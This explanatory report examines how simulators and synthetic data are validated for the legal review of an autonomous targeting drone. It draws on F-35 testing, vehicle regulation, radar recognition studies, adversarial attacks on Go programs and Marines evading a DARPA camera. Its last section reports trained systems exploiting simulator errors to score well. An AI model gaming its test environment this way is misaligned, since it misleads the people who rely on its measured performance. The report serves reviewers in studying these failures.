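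The programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, some of them in the models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the testers' proposed workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate and let it go ahead. Pilots completed the last trial on 21 September. By then the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s (Breaking Defense, 2023). A legal review based on these results would have come years after the aircraft entered service.

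The trials' findings on the F-35's combat performance are secret. DOT&E sent them to Pentagon leaders in a classified report in February 2024, and the leaders approved full-rate production the next month, according to the 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a copy with the overall conclusions blacked out. Its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes readable passages that describe faults in real aircraft that a simulator could easily miss. The F-35's gun could not hit its targets because of problems with its design and installation. Every F-35A sortie used an aircraft whose stealth coating or shape did not meet the standard for avoiding detection. A simulator that models the aircraft as ordered, with a correctly installed gun and perfect stealth, may overstate how well the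 delivered aircraft would perform.

The accreditation also did not cover the next versions of the F-35's software, and nobody had configured the JSE for them, so testers could not use it (DOT&E, 2024). The following version needs a new aircraft model and another round of validation. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* chapter for fiscal year 2025 puts accreditation in fiscal 2027, a year later than previously planned. Caution about new versions seems justified, since testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new software in fiscal 2025, many of them about functions that had worked before.

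For the example drone, the reviewer should expect a comparison with flight data, a list of known defects, an official's reasons for accepting them, and an accreditation that names a software version. If the simulator runs the drone's actual flight software, the developer would have to repeat the simulated attacks after updating that software, although the simulated world might still be valid.

The precedent is weaker on target recognition. The F-35's pilots learned to recognise things in the real world before they entered the simulator, while the drone learned mostly from rendered images, so the shared-simulator problem is much more serious for the drone. In addition, the JSE trials tested how well the F-35 fights. A simulator can be good enough for that but contain too few civilians, or none, to help answer a question about distinction.

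### What makers of driverless cars must document

Carmakers use simulators as well as road tests because they can't drive a test car long enough to meet every dangerous situation. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests to get a fully automated vehicle approved must first show that its simulator is credible. It collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. The regulation doesn't cover weapons, but a weapons reviewer could adopt nearly all of this procedure.

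How closely the authority examines a simulator depends on how a mistake would affect human safety and how much influence the simulated results have. The example drone would qualify for the fullest scrutiny on both counts because it can kill people and nearly all of its test record is simulated.

The manufacturer must state what the test is for, what assumptions it made and where the simulator stops being reliable. It must also list the scenarios it used for validation and justify how large a gap it allows between simulated and real results. For the drone, this part of the handbook would show whether anyone had compared simulated tractors with real ones, and in what weather.

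Next, the manufacturer documents the input data, including which data it used to validate the models, whether they cover everything the simulator is supposed to imitate, and how it tuned the models to fit. It also has to consider noise and bias in the sensors that recorded the data. The drone's developer should be able to provide the place, date, camera and vehicle type for each of its 4,000 real images. If it took them all on one range in July, they don't justify trusting the simulator's images of snow.

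The comparison with physical tests can start with separate models of the surroundings, the sensors and the vehicle, then move on to combinations of them. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as detection rate or braking distance, and shows that the results meet the thresholds it has set. For the drone, the simulator's rate of one wrong engagement in 5,000 attacks predicts only 0.012 wrong engagements in 60 live trials, so the absence of any in those trials barely tests the simulator. The developer would learn more by comparing things that happen on every flight, such as the distance at which the software recognised the target and how confident it was in each camera frame. Sixty flights would supply thousands of frames, but these would provide less evidence than thousands of independent observations because successive frames are nearly identical.

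The manufacturer must then work out how uncertain the results are. It estimates the uncertainty in its data, model settings and modelling assumptions, if possible by comparing different kinds of model. It carries these uncertainties through the simulator to see how much the result could change, and adds a safety margin. It also tries to separate chance variation, which it can only estimate, from ignorance, which more research could reduce. Suppose that reasonable changes to the haze, mud and camera noise in the drone's simulator moved the error rate anywhere between one in 8,000 and one in 900. A state that had set its limit at one in 1,000 could not rely on the developer's single figure of one in 5,000.

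The manufacturer must also give reasons to trust the team that validated the simulator and the team that uses it, including their training. If the manufacturer relies on outside suppliers, it must explain why it trusts their work. For example, a drone developer that bought its tank models from an animation studio would have to explain how it knew the models were accurate.

Finally, the manufacturer must keep the version of the simulator that produced its evidence and be able to trace each result to the set-up used. If a simulation involves chance, engineers must be able to repeat each run exactly. The drone's reviewer could then ask to see all 20 wrong engagements replayed. If 15 of them involved buses at dusk, a ban on attacks at dusk might remove most of the known risk, but if they had nothing in common, a useful restriction would be much harder to write.

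The scheme leaves a lot to the manufacturer, which sets its own thresholds. The authority may carry out physical tests of the simulator but does not have to. The regulation separately lists driving tests for the vehicle itself, including ones in which a dummy car cuts in ahead. It also defines an unreasonable risk as one greater than that of a comparable vehicle with a human driver, which gives the authority a benchmark that Article 36 does not provide.

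Governments have since agreed on similar rules for a much larger market. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, with support from China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Manufacturers' virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. One of the new instruments is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site's *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

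The UN rules depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, a form of assurance case in which the manufacturer argues that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley noted in its analysis of the draft rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that regulators could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests to check the argument.

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after sale, and under the EU regulation they report every year on whether performance on the road is consistent with what they showed before approval. Because the cars drive in ordinary traffic every day, this monitoring has a fair chance of revealing a mistake in the simulator. The example drone might be stored for years and then take part in hundreds of attacks in its first week of war, so its reviewer has more reason than a car regulator to find the simulator's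 mistakes beforehand.

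## Why performance changes between simulation and the field

Systems perform differently in the field for several ordinary reasons, and engineers have measured the effect of some of them. The best public figures come from radar images of military vehicles and from aircraft that learned to fly in simulation. These figures show how large the gap between simulated and real performance has been in other systems and how far engineers have narrowed it, but they can't be used to determine the example drone's real error rate.

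### Where the gap comes from

Exact physics takes too long to calculate, so simulators use approximations. The example drone's simulator might have a steady wind, for instance, while real wind swirls behind trees and buildings. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes similar compromises in a set of simulated radar images paired with real ones. Rigorously calculating how a radar pulse scatters off a vehicle was impractical, so the simulation used an approximation. The vehicle models were also idealised, without the dents, dirt and manufacturing variations of real vehicles.

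Simulated signals are often too clean, and adding noise only partly fixes this. A simulator can add random speckle to each image, but real noise often has a pattern, such as a row of pixels that is always too bright. Software trained without that pattern may treat it as part of a vehicle.

Surfaces are another weak point. Artists colour a 3D model by wrapping it in flat images called textures, and the software may learn to rely on a detail in them, like the mud in the earlier example. In radar the equivalent problem is the material, because metal reflects much more strongly than wood. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) reports that the simulator treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal.

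Simulated scenes also tend to lack clutter, meaning everything in view that is not the target. In the SAMPLE images the simulated ground is flat and empty, whereas the real ground had slopes, rocks, plants and different soils. A weapon performs better in an empty scene than it would in the field because there is nothing else for it to attack. Background brightness also affects performance. When Camus and colleagues trained the same network on simulated radar images with different background levels, it recognised 26 per cent of real vehicles with a badly chosen level and 43 per cent with a level close to the true one.

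Finally, a simulator can render every image accurately and still present the wrong mix of situations. Suppose the drone's software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If half of 1,000 simulated vehicles are tanks, it picks out 475 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, so about 1 per cent of its choices are wrong. On a real road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it picks out nine or ten tanks and about ten civilian vehicles. More than half its choices are now wrong, although the software and image quality are the same.

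All this happens without any enemy effort to fool the drone, which would widen the gap further.

### A limit on field error, in theory

Learning theorists have a formula for a model that learns in one setting and works in another. The standard version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In words, a model's error rate in the field is at most its error rate in simulation, plus a measure of the distance between the two settings, plus a residual term. In symbols:

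E_field(h) ≤ E_sim(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the model, and E is the share of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a tank?", that it gets wrong in each setting. The distance d depends on all the models that the training program could have produced. For any two of these models, the rate at which they disagree may differ between simulation and the field, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The residual term λ is the lowest sum of simulation error and field error that any one of these models achieves.

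The proof is short. Call that best combined model g.

1. If h is wrong about a scene in the field, then either g is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. So h's field error is at most g's field error plus the rate at which h and g disagree in the field.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree in the field at most ½d more often than in simulation.
3. In simulation they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most h's simulated error plus g's simulated error.
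4. Adding these up gives h's simulated error, ½d, and g's error in both settings, which is λ.

The formula is correct, but it is hard to get a useful number from it. If each of the example drone's attacks is treated as one yes-or-no question, its simulated error is 0.0002. To show with the formula that its field error is at most 0.001, the developer would have to show that ½d + λ is at most 0.0008.

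Getting a useful guarantee from the formula is almost hopeless with large neural networks. They are so flexible that training could probably produce two models that agree on every rendered picture and disagree on every photograph. The difference between their two disagreement rates would be 100 per cent, so ½d is 1, and the formula guarantees only that the drone's error rate is at most 100 per cent. Engineers can get a smaller distance by considering a narrower family of models, but they then have to measure it very precisely. If two models disagree on about half of all scenes, an estimate of their disagreement rate from 4,000 field images will typically be off by about 0.8 percentage points through chance alone, which is ten times the whole allowance.

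The residual term is a bigger problem because the developer cannot estimate it from unlabelled images alone. Suppose a drone has a heat camera and its software classifies vehicles only by whether they are hot. In the simulator, half the vehicles are tanks that have just been driving and half are parked tractors, so the software learns that hot vehicles are tanks. In the field, the tanks are waiting in ambush with cold engines while the farmers are using their tractors. Half the vehicles are hot in both settings, so the unlabelled heat readings look the same and d is zero, yet the rule that was always right in simulation is now always wrong. The formula still holds because λ is 1, but the developer could find that out only by checking which of the hot vehicles in the field were tanks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that engineers usually need at least some labelled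 data from the new setting to estimate this term.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learning method can be sure of success in a new setting without labelled examples from it, unless that setting is like the training setting and some single model does well in both. A reviewer can't assume either condition about a battlefield, so the developer has to record and label real vehicles.

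### Radar images and the SAMPLE dataset

In synthetic aperture radar, an aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. It works by day or night and through cloud. The echo from a tank changes greatly with the viewing angle, so a recognition model needs images from all sides. Researchers usually test such models on MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s. The standard test uses ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer.

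US Air Force researchers created the SAMPLE dataset by making simulated versions of some MSTAR radar images. The radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch could affect the echo. The team therefore adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment on its 3D models to match photographs taken during the original measurements. The simulated vehicles looked much like the real ones. A network trained on real images classified other real images almost perfectly, but one trained only on the simulated images did far worse on real images.

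Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) seemed to have nearly solved the problem in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*. They trained networks only on the simulated SAMPLE images and tested them on the real ones. An ordinary network got 64 per cent right. To try to stop networks relying on fine details, they added random noise to the training images, switched off parts of the network at random, and softened the labels so that the network never became completely certain. With all three, accuracy rose to 91 per cent. Averaging the answers of several networks brought the best results to almost 95 per cent.

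Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux thought the test was too easy. In each pair, the simulated vehicle was almost identical to the real one and sat in the same place in the picture. Lining up the images this way requires already knowing which vehicle the radar has seen. The researchers therefore put the real images back in their original positions and added different versions of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 troop carrier. The best accuracy on this test was 49 per cent. When they also shifted the training images at random, so that the networks could not depend on position, the best accuracy was 66 per cent.

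Camus and colleagues then built a new simulated training set with 3D models from the internet. These models had errors that a military's models of foreign vehicles might easily have. The bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position, the lorry was 40 centimetres too long, and some of the turrets pointed the wrong way. The method that had scored 91 per cent on SAMPLE now scored 20 per cent on real images. They concluded that nobody could have detected the poor results during training. This is perhaps the study's most worrying finding for a legal reviewer, because a developer without real test images would have had no warning.

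Training on real images doesn't guarantee success either. The same researchers trained a network on real radar images of one T-72 and tested it on real images of other T-72s, which carried different equipment. Its accuracy fell from 93 to 72 per cent on T-72s, and from 80 to 68 per cent on the BMP-2. Their method, trained entirely on simulated images, scored 77 per cent on the T-72 and 80 per cent on the BMP-2. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the network that learned from real images used an older training method, and it covers only two vehicle types. But the results do raise the question of whether the example drone's 60 live trials all used the same few tanks.

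### Newer radar results

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. Most of the recent figures here come from Scalian DS, a French company working with the country's defence procurement agency. Scalian DS develops radar simulators, so it has an interest in the results, although the MSTAR test images are public.

The company compared two of its simulators in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). MOCEM searches a 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates the echo from each. Salsa follows rays as they bounce around the vehicle. The comparison used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both. Networks trained on MOCEM's images recognised 80.6 per cent of real vehicles, against 86.4 per cent for Salsa's. The difference of nearly six percentage points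 came from how each program calculated the echoes. A reviewer who judged the images by eye would have missed it, because both simulators' images were hard to tell from real ones.

Training on both sets of images raised accuracy to 87.9 per cent, perhaps because the simulators have different errors. Camus and colleagues support these results with similar ones from another radar and other vehicles. In their trial, the team that trained the networks had never seen the test images, which makes it much harder to tune a system to a test, even by accident.

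Some of the remaining errors matter more to lawyers than others. The network misidentified about a fifth of the T-72s as T-62s, an older tank of similar size. Counting the two as one class raised accuracy to 92 per cent, and a reviewer would seldom care which kind of tank the drone had hit. A more serious limitation is that the network had to assign every picture to one of ten classes, and the test contained no buses or farm tractors. A reviewer therefore cannot use the 88 per cent accuracy on this test to estimate how often such a system would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

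The newest study looked at one cause of the gap in isolation. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the ground changes how the vehicle looks. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, made separate training sets that differed only in the ground, then tested the resulting networks on the real MSTAR images:

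| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9 |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4 |
| Gently undulating | 82.3 |
| Highly rugged | 85.5 |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4 |

Leaving out this one effect lowered accuracy by more than eight points. When the team let each simulated ray cover a square millimetre of the scene instead of a square centimetre, making the 21,600 images took about seven hours instead of seven minutes, and accuracy did not improve. A developer's claim that its simulator is "high fidelity" therefore means little unless the simulator accurately reproduces the things that affect recognition.

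The study also offers a rare comparison between a simulated test and a real one. Networks trained on all nine kinds of rough ground got 93.6 per cent of new simulated images right. When the team averaged five of these networks, they got 87 per cent of real images right. The error rate therefore roughly doubled, from about 6 per cent to 13 per cent, even though the team had made the simulated test harder by distorting its images to imitate the sim-to-real gap.

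The difference in percentage points is a better guide to the example drone's problem than the ratio. The ratio comes from one radar, one set of vehicles and one simulator, so it would be wrong to double the drone's error rate because of it. Engineers in this field consider it a success to close a gap of one or two percentage points, but a gap of even one percentage point in wrong engagements would be 50 times the drone's entire simulated error rate of 0.02 per cent.

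Even the real test, which used MSTAR data, was relatively easy. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger radar dataset, cautions that results on MSTAR cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because the data was collected under ideal conditions. As far as Camus and colleagues know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field.

### Racing drones and fighter aircraft

Flying skills seem to transfer from simulation better than recognition skills do, at least when engineers correct the simulator with data from real flights. The best documented case is Swift, a small racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift learned to fly through a course of seven gates by trial and error in a simulator, which took about 50 minutes on one workstation.

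In the real world, the drone did not accelerate quite as the simulator predicted, and its estimate of its own position drifted as its camera shook and the images blurred. The team flew the drone around the real course while a motion-capture system, a set of cameras that tracks an object precisely, recorded its actual position. From the recordings they built one statistical model of the errors in the simulated motion and another of the errors in the position estimates. They added both to the simulator and trained Swift further in the corrected version.

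Swift then raced three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time by about half a second. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. These are the developers' figures, but the races were against outside pilots and the results are easy to check. The developers also acknowledge that Swift's vision system depends on the surroundings looking as they did in training. A change in the lighting could make it fail.

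Swift raced in a hall that its developers controlled. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi, beating human champions on a course the organisers had designed. The drone used a single forward-facing camera.

The US military has also moved AI pilots from simulation to real aircraft. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held simulated dogfights in which an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons. A test official said afterwards that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as expected.

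By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, at times within 2,000 feet of it. According to DARPA, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. When DARPA announced the flights in 2024, it did not say who had won or give scores that outsiders could compare with the simulations. One aim of its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is to build simulation models that account for their own uncertainty and improve as flight data comes in.

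Sweden's Gripen E fighter flew in 2025 with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. The aircraft's maker, Saab, reported three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot on board. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. All public information about Centaur's performance comes from Saab and Helsing, which did not release an error rate or a comparison with simulation.

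These flights are good evidence that software trained in simulation can control a real aircraft, but they provide much less evidence about a weapon that chooses its own targets. Engineers know the aerodynamics of an F-16 in great detail and can record exactly what the aircraft does, so they can find and correct the simulator's errors. The software in the fighter tests also didn't need to distinguish its opponent from civilian traffic.

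### What the remedies do for the weapon and for the reviewer

Engineers have three main ways to narrow the gap between performance in simulation and in the field. Each tends to improve the system, but some leave the reviewer with less evidence.

One way to narrow the gap is to randomise the simulator. Engineers don't know exactly how bright the background or how noisy the sensor will be, so they vary both from image to image and hope that the real values fall within the range. When Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux randomised the background, noise, image resolution and vehicle position, accuracy on real images was 25 percentage points higher than with a badly chosen fixed background and 7 points higher than with a well-chosen one. Accuracy reached 75 per cent when they combined this with other methods, including training on images that the software had altered to be as confusing as possible. The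 2026 networks trained on nine kinds of ground did about as well as those trained only on the best one, so their developers no longer had to guess which kind to use.

The ranges used for randomising are written down, so a reviewer can see which conditions the system has trained on. If the drone's simulator varied visibility between 2 and 10 kilometres, the developer has no basis for a claim about thick fog. But randomising helps only with the features that somebody thought to vary. It also makes an overall error rate harder to interpret, because engineers choose the ranges to make training work, not to match how often each condition occurs in war.

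Engineers can instead fit the simulator to measurements, as the Swift team did. This can produce large gains from little data, but the gains are limited to the system and setting measured. Swift's corrections, for example, described one drone on one course. Close fitting can also make test results misleading. SAMPLE's makers matched their simulated vehicles so closely to particular real ones that test results on those vehicles looked far better than results on others.

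The third remedy is to include some real data in training. Camus and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks learned to retouch simulated radar images to look real, with accuracies of almost 95 per cent. The retouching did not work for vehicle types missing from the real examples. An army with no real images of an enemy's newest tank would therefore get little help recognising it, even though that is the vehicle it most needs to recognise. According to Deng, too much synthetic data can also make performance worse, and virtually every AI system has a best amount, which depends on what both the synthetic and the real data contain.

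Real images used for training also can't serve as test evidence, and all 4,000 of the example drone's real images were used for training. The 2025 radar study concluded that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator or checking a finished model than for training one. If that holds for cameras too, the developer could have given the reviewer much stronger evidence by keeping real images for testing, with little loss in the drone's performance.

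Real test recordings can also become less useful as evidence if developers repeatedly adjust a system to do well on them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. For the drone, a reviewer might ask how many earlier versions failed the live trials before one passed without a wrong engagement. If the developer changed the software after each failure and went back to the same range, the clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

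### How generated data can reduce or repeat bias

Some errors affect certain people or objects more than others because of who or what appears in the data. In two publications on synthetic data, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) concludes that such data can either reduce this bias or make it worse.

Synthetic data can reduce bias by filling gaps. If a dataset has 5,000 images of tanks in summer and 50 in snow, engineers can generate more snow scenes until the two are balanced. Deng describes several ways to do this, including SMOTE, which creates new examples of a rare class by blending existing ones. He also cites a study of air pollution in which a model trained on synthetic data made better predictions than one trained on the original recordings, possibly because the synthetic data filled in readings that a broken sensor had missed. Developers sometimes introduce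 a bias on purpose, for example by including far more cyberattacks in the training data than would normally occur on a network, so that the system learns to detect them.

Adding training examples does not always add information. If engineers blend 50 real snow scenes to make 5,000, the larger set still reflects only those 50. If all 50 came from one valley, the software may have learned to recognise tanks only in that valley.

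The way bias enters synthetic data depends on how the data is made. When people write the rules for a simulator, they build in their own assumptions, including ones they are unaware of. A designer who has seen armed groups only in news footage might put fighters in every pickup truck. When a model learns from real recordings and then generates new ones, it can copy and exaggerate whatever was unusual about the originals. Deng gives the example of software that has no category for gender or race but absorbs assumptions about them by picking up on clothing or signs of weapons. Mantellassi's *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, UNIDIR's report on a 2024 seminar, raises the concern that synthetic data can "perpetuate and even reinterpret" biases in the original data.

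The example drone attacks vehicles, not people, but the same thing could happen to it. Suppose most of the developer's real photographs of pickup trucks came from military reports about armed groups. A model trained on those photographs would generate thousands more pickups with guns on the back and very few with furniture or sheep. The drone might then mistake an ordinary pickup for a military vehicle. It would probably still pass a simulated test that used pictures from the same generator, and its mistakes would harm people in regions where families drive pickups.

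The problem can grow if developers train each new generator on the output of the last. Mantellassi notes research on "model collapse", in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output gradually drift from the original data and become less accurate. Rare cases tend to disappear from the output early. In a weapon's training data, these could include an ambulance with unusual markings or a tank whose crew is surrendering.

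Synthetic data may have an advantage over real data here because people trust it less. Deng reports a suggestion that this distrust could lead militaries to set up checks that they would not think of applying to real recordings. For the drone, the reviewer could usefully ask for separate results on real photographs from several regions for each kind of vehicle that the developer added or multiplied with generated images. Without such photographs, the reviewer cannot know whether the generated images corrected the bias or repeated it.

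## Enemies, disguises and other conditions a simulator leaves out

An enemy adapts to what the example drone does, unlike the dust, haze and camera noise that also make it less accurate. Tank crews who learn that a drone is hunting them will try to fool it, drop the tricks that fail and copy the ones that work. A mistake that the drone would rarely make by chance can then become a daily one.

### What an enemy can do to the drone

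A disguise hides a target or makes it look like something else. Armies have long used nets, paint and branches for this. A decoy is a worthless object, such as an inflatable tank, that looks like a target. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, which can cut a drone off from its operator or from the satellites it uses to navigate.

Machine learning has made a new kind of deception possible. Crafted inputs are patterns chosen to mislead a particular kind of software, and they need not fool a person. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and recognition software identified the apple as an iPod.

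These tricks have different legal consequences. If a disguise works, the tank survives, which is a military problem but not a legal one unless the drone keeps searching and attacks a tractor instead. A decoy wastes a drone, but the warhead still explodes, perhaps next to houses. Jamming can stop the operator from calling off an attack. In the worst case, which Buchan mentions, somebody alters a school bus so that a weapon misidentifies it as a military transport.

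### Why random tests miss the worst case

A random test draws scenes from a mix of typical conditions and measures how often the drone goes wrong on average. An enemy looks for the worst scene it can create. Let p(x) be how often scene x comes up in the test, and e(x) the chance that the drone makes a wrong engagement in that scene. Then:

Random testing estimates the sum of p(x) · e(x) over all scenes.

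An enemy looks for the largest e(x) among the scenes it can bring about.

The enemy's calculation does not include p(x), so it doesn't matter how rare the scene was in the test.

Suppose a paint pattern makes the drone mistake a lorry for a tank half the time, and the pattern appears by chance in one simulated attack in a million. A run of 100,000 attacks has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even ten million attacks would include it only about ten times. That would add roughly five wrong engagements to the 2,000 expected anyway, so the engineers would probably not notice.

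An enemy might discover the pattern and paint it on civilian lorries, to waste the drones or to get their owner blamed for the deaths. If the drone encountered the pattern in 1 per cent of its real attacks, its overall error rate would rise to about one in 190, 26 times the simulated rate, even if the simulator had been perfectly accurate about everything it showed.

### How trained opponents beat strong Go programs

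The clearest experiments on this problem come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing a huge number of games against itself, which might be expected to expose its weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs purely to beat KataGo. The attackers could check which moves KataGo favoured in any position but could not see the numbers inside its network. Against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, the first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

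The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo without the added rule, at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

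Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Operators should therefore be wary of relying on a weapon's confidence score to warn them of a trick.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

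KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In another, they used a different type of neural network. The table gives the results for attackers trained against each defence. The first row is from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

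| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | Games the attacker won (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47 |
| More of the same training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| Examples of newer attacks added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78 |

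The defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computing. Another new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. However, none of the defences held against every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human can easily learn to handle.

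Unlike the Go researchers, an enemy can't play thousands of practice games against the example drone unless it captures one or builds something similar. The ring attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against one other strong program and 3.5 per cent against another. But once people understood the trick, they used it to beat several programs that the attacker had never trained against. An enemy also has more freedom than a Go player, who can only place a stone or pass.

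### Testing with an opponent

In adversarial testing, a team or a program plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the system fail. The United States requires tests of autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries, and given the Go results, other states' reviewers should probably want them too. For the example drone, one team might search for failures in the simulator while another tries nets, decoys and jamming on a range. Both tests are necessary because the simulator may render a camouflage net inaccurately, so a trick that works in simulation may fail on the range, and vice versa.

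If an adversarial testing team finds no weakness in three months, the reviewer learns that the drone is hard to fool with that much time, skill and access to the software. This is not an ordinary error rate, so the reviewer also needs to know what the team had to work with and which tricks it tried. If the team finds a weakness and the developer fixes it, somebody has to search again, because KataGo's repairs stopped the old attackers but not the new ones.

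Opponents don't need to be engineers to fool an AI system. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a story he heard from Phil Root of DARPA. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a DARPA system to train it to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held the branches of a fir tree in front of him.

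This anecdote comes with no test report or detection rate, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it does not indicate what such systems could do in 2023. But it does show that an opponent may not need a copy of the software or technical training. The Marines had neither, and they beat the software in a day by moving in ways that its training data did not include.

### When the system exploits the simulator

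Training by trial and error also searches for behaviour that scores highly, whether the score comes from skilful flying or from a mistake in the simulator's physics. It may therefore find mistakes that the simulator's builders never noticed.

Researchers have seen for years that simulated systems can benefit from a simulator's errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of cases from software that imitates natural selection, describes simulated creatures that evolved bodies of only a few cells. The simulator moved time forward in larger steps for small bodies, which made its physics less accurate, and the creatures benefited from the resulting errors.

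*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects newer examples. In one, researchers trained two teams of simulated characters to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to "surf" over walls on boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through a wall and out of the play area so the seekers couldn't use them.

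Another example involved a learned simulator, in this case a neural network trained to imitate the video game *Doom*. A program that practised in the simulator found a way of moving that stopped monsters' fireballs from forming. This trick doesn't work in the real game, but the researchers would have recorded an excellent score if they had tested the program only in the simulator.

Making a simulator more accurate does not necessarily make it better for training. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) made 18 versions of a published simulator of a four-legged robot by training it further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original over both one step and eight, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed the walking test. The tests covered one robot with one gait and used a physics program in place of the real machine. By contrast,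 in *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) matched their simulated motors to real ones and found that a small robot could walk using what it had learned in simulation.

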